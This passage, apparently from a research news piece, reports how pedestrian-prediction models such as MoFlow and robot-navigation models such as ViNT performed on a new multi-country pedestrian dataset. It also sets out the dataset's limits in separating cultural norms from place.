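Marpally and colleagues tested existing models on the new data. Programs that predict where pedestrians will walk did worse than on the older recordings they had trained on. The newest, MoFlow, had an average error of 0.59 meters in predicting where a person would be 4.8 seconds later, up from 0.41 meters on the older recordings. For people who were moving, the error was 1.06 meters. The researchers also tested two models that steer robots from camera images. One of them, ViNT, ended up an average of 0.85 meters from the human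 operator's position, compared with 0.46 meters on a dataset that had been part of its training. But its error was almost as large, 0.83 meters, on another dataset it hadn't trained on, so unfamiliar scenes in general may explain the drop in performance as well as unfamiliar norms do. Training robots to adapt to the local culture is still only a plan.

The recordings can't fully separate culture from place, since Singapore, Spain and Germany each contributed a single site and most of the sites were university campuses. They also show what pedestrians do but not what they demand of each other, so keeping right may be a norm or only a convenience. The robot would keep right either way, but it would owe people an apology for straying to the left only if keeping right is a norm. To find out, researchers would have to record how people react to a robot on the left, or ask them.
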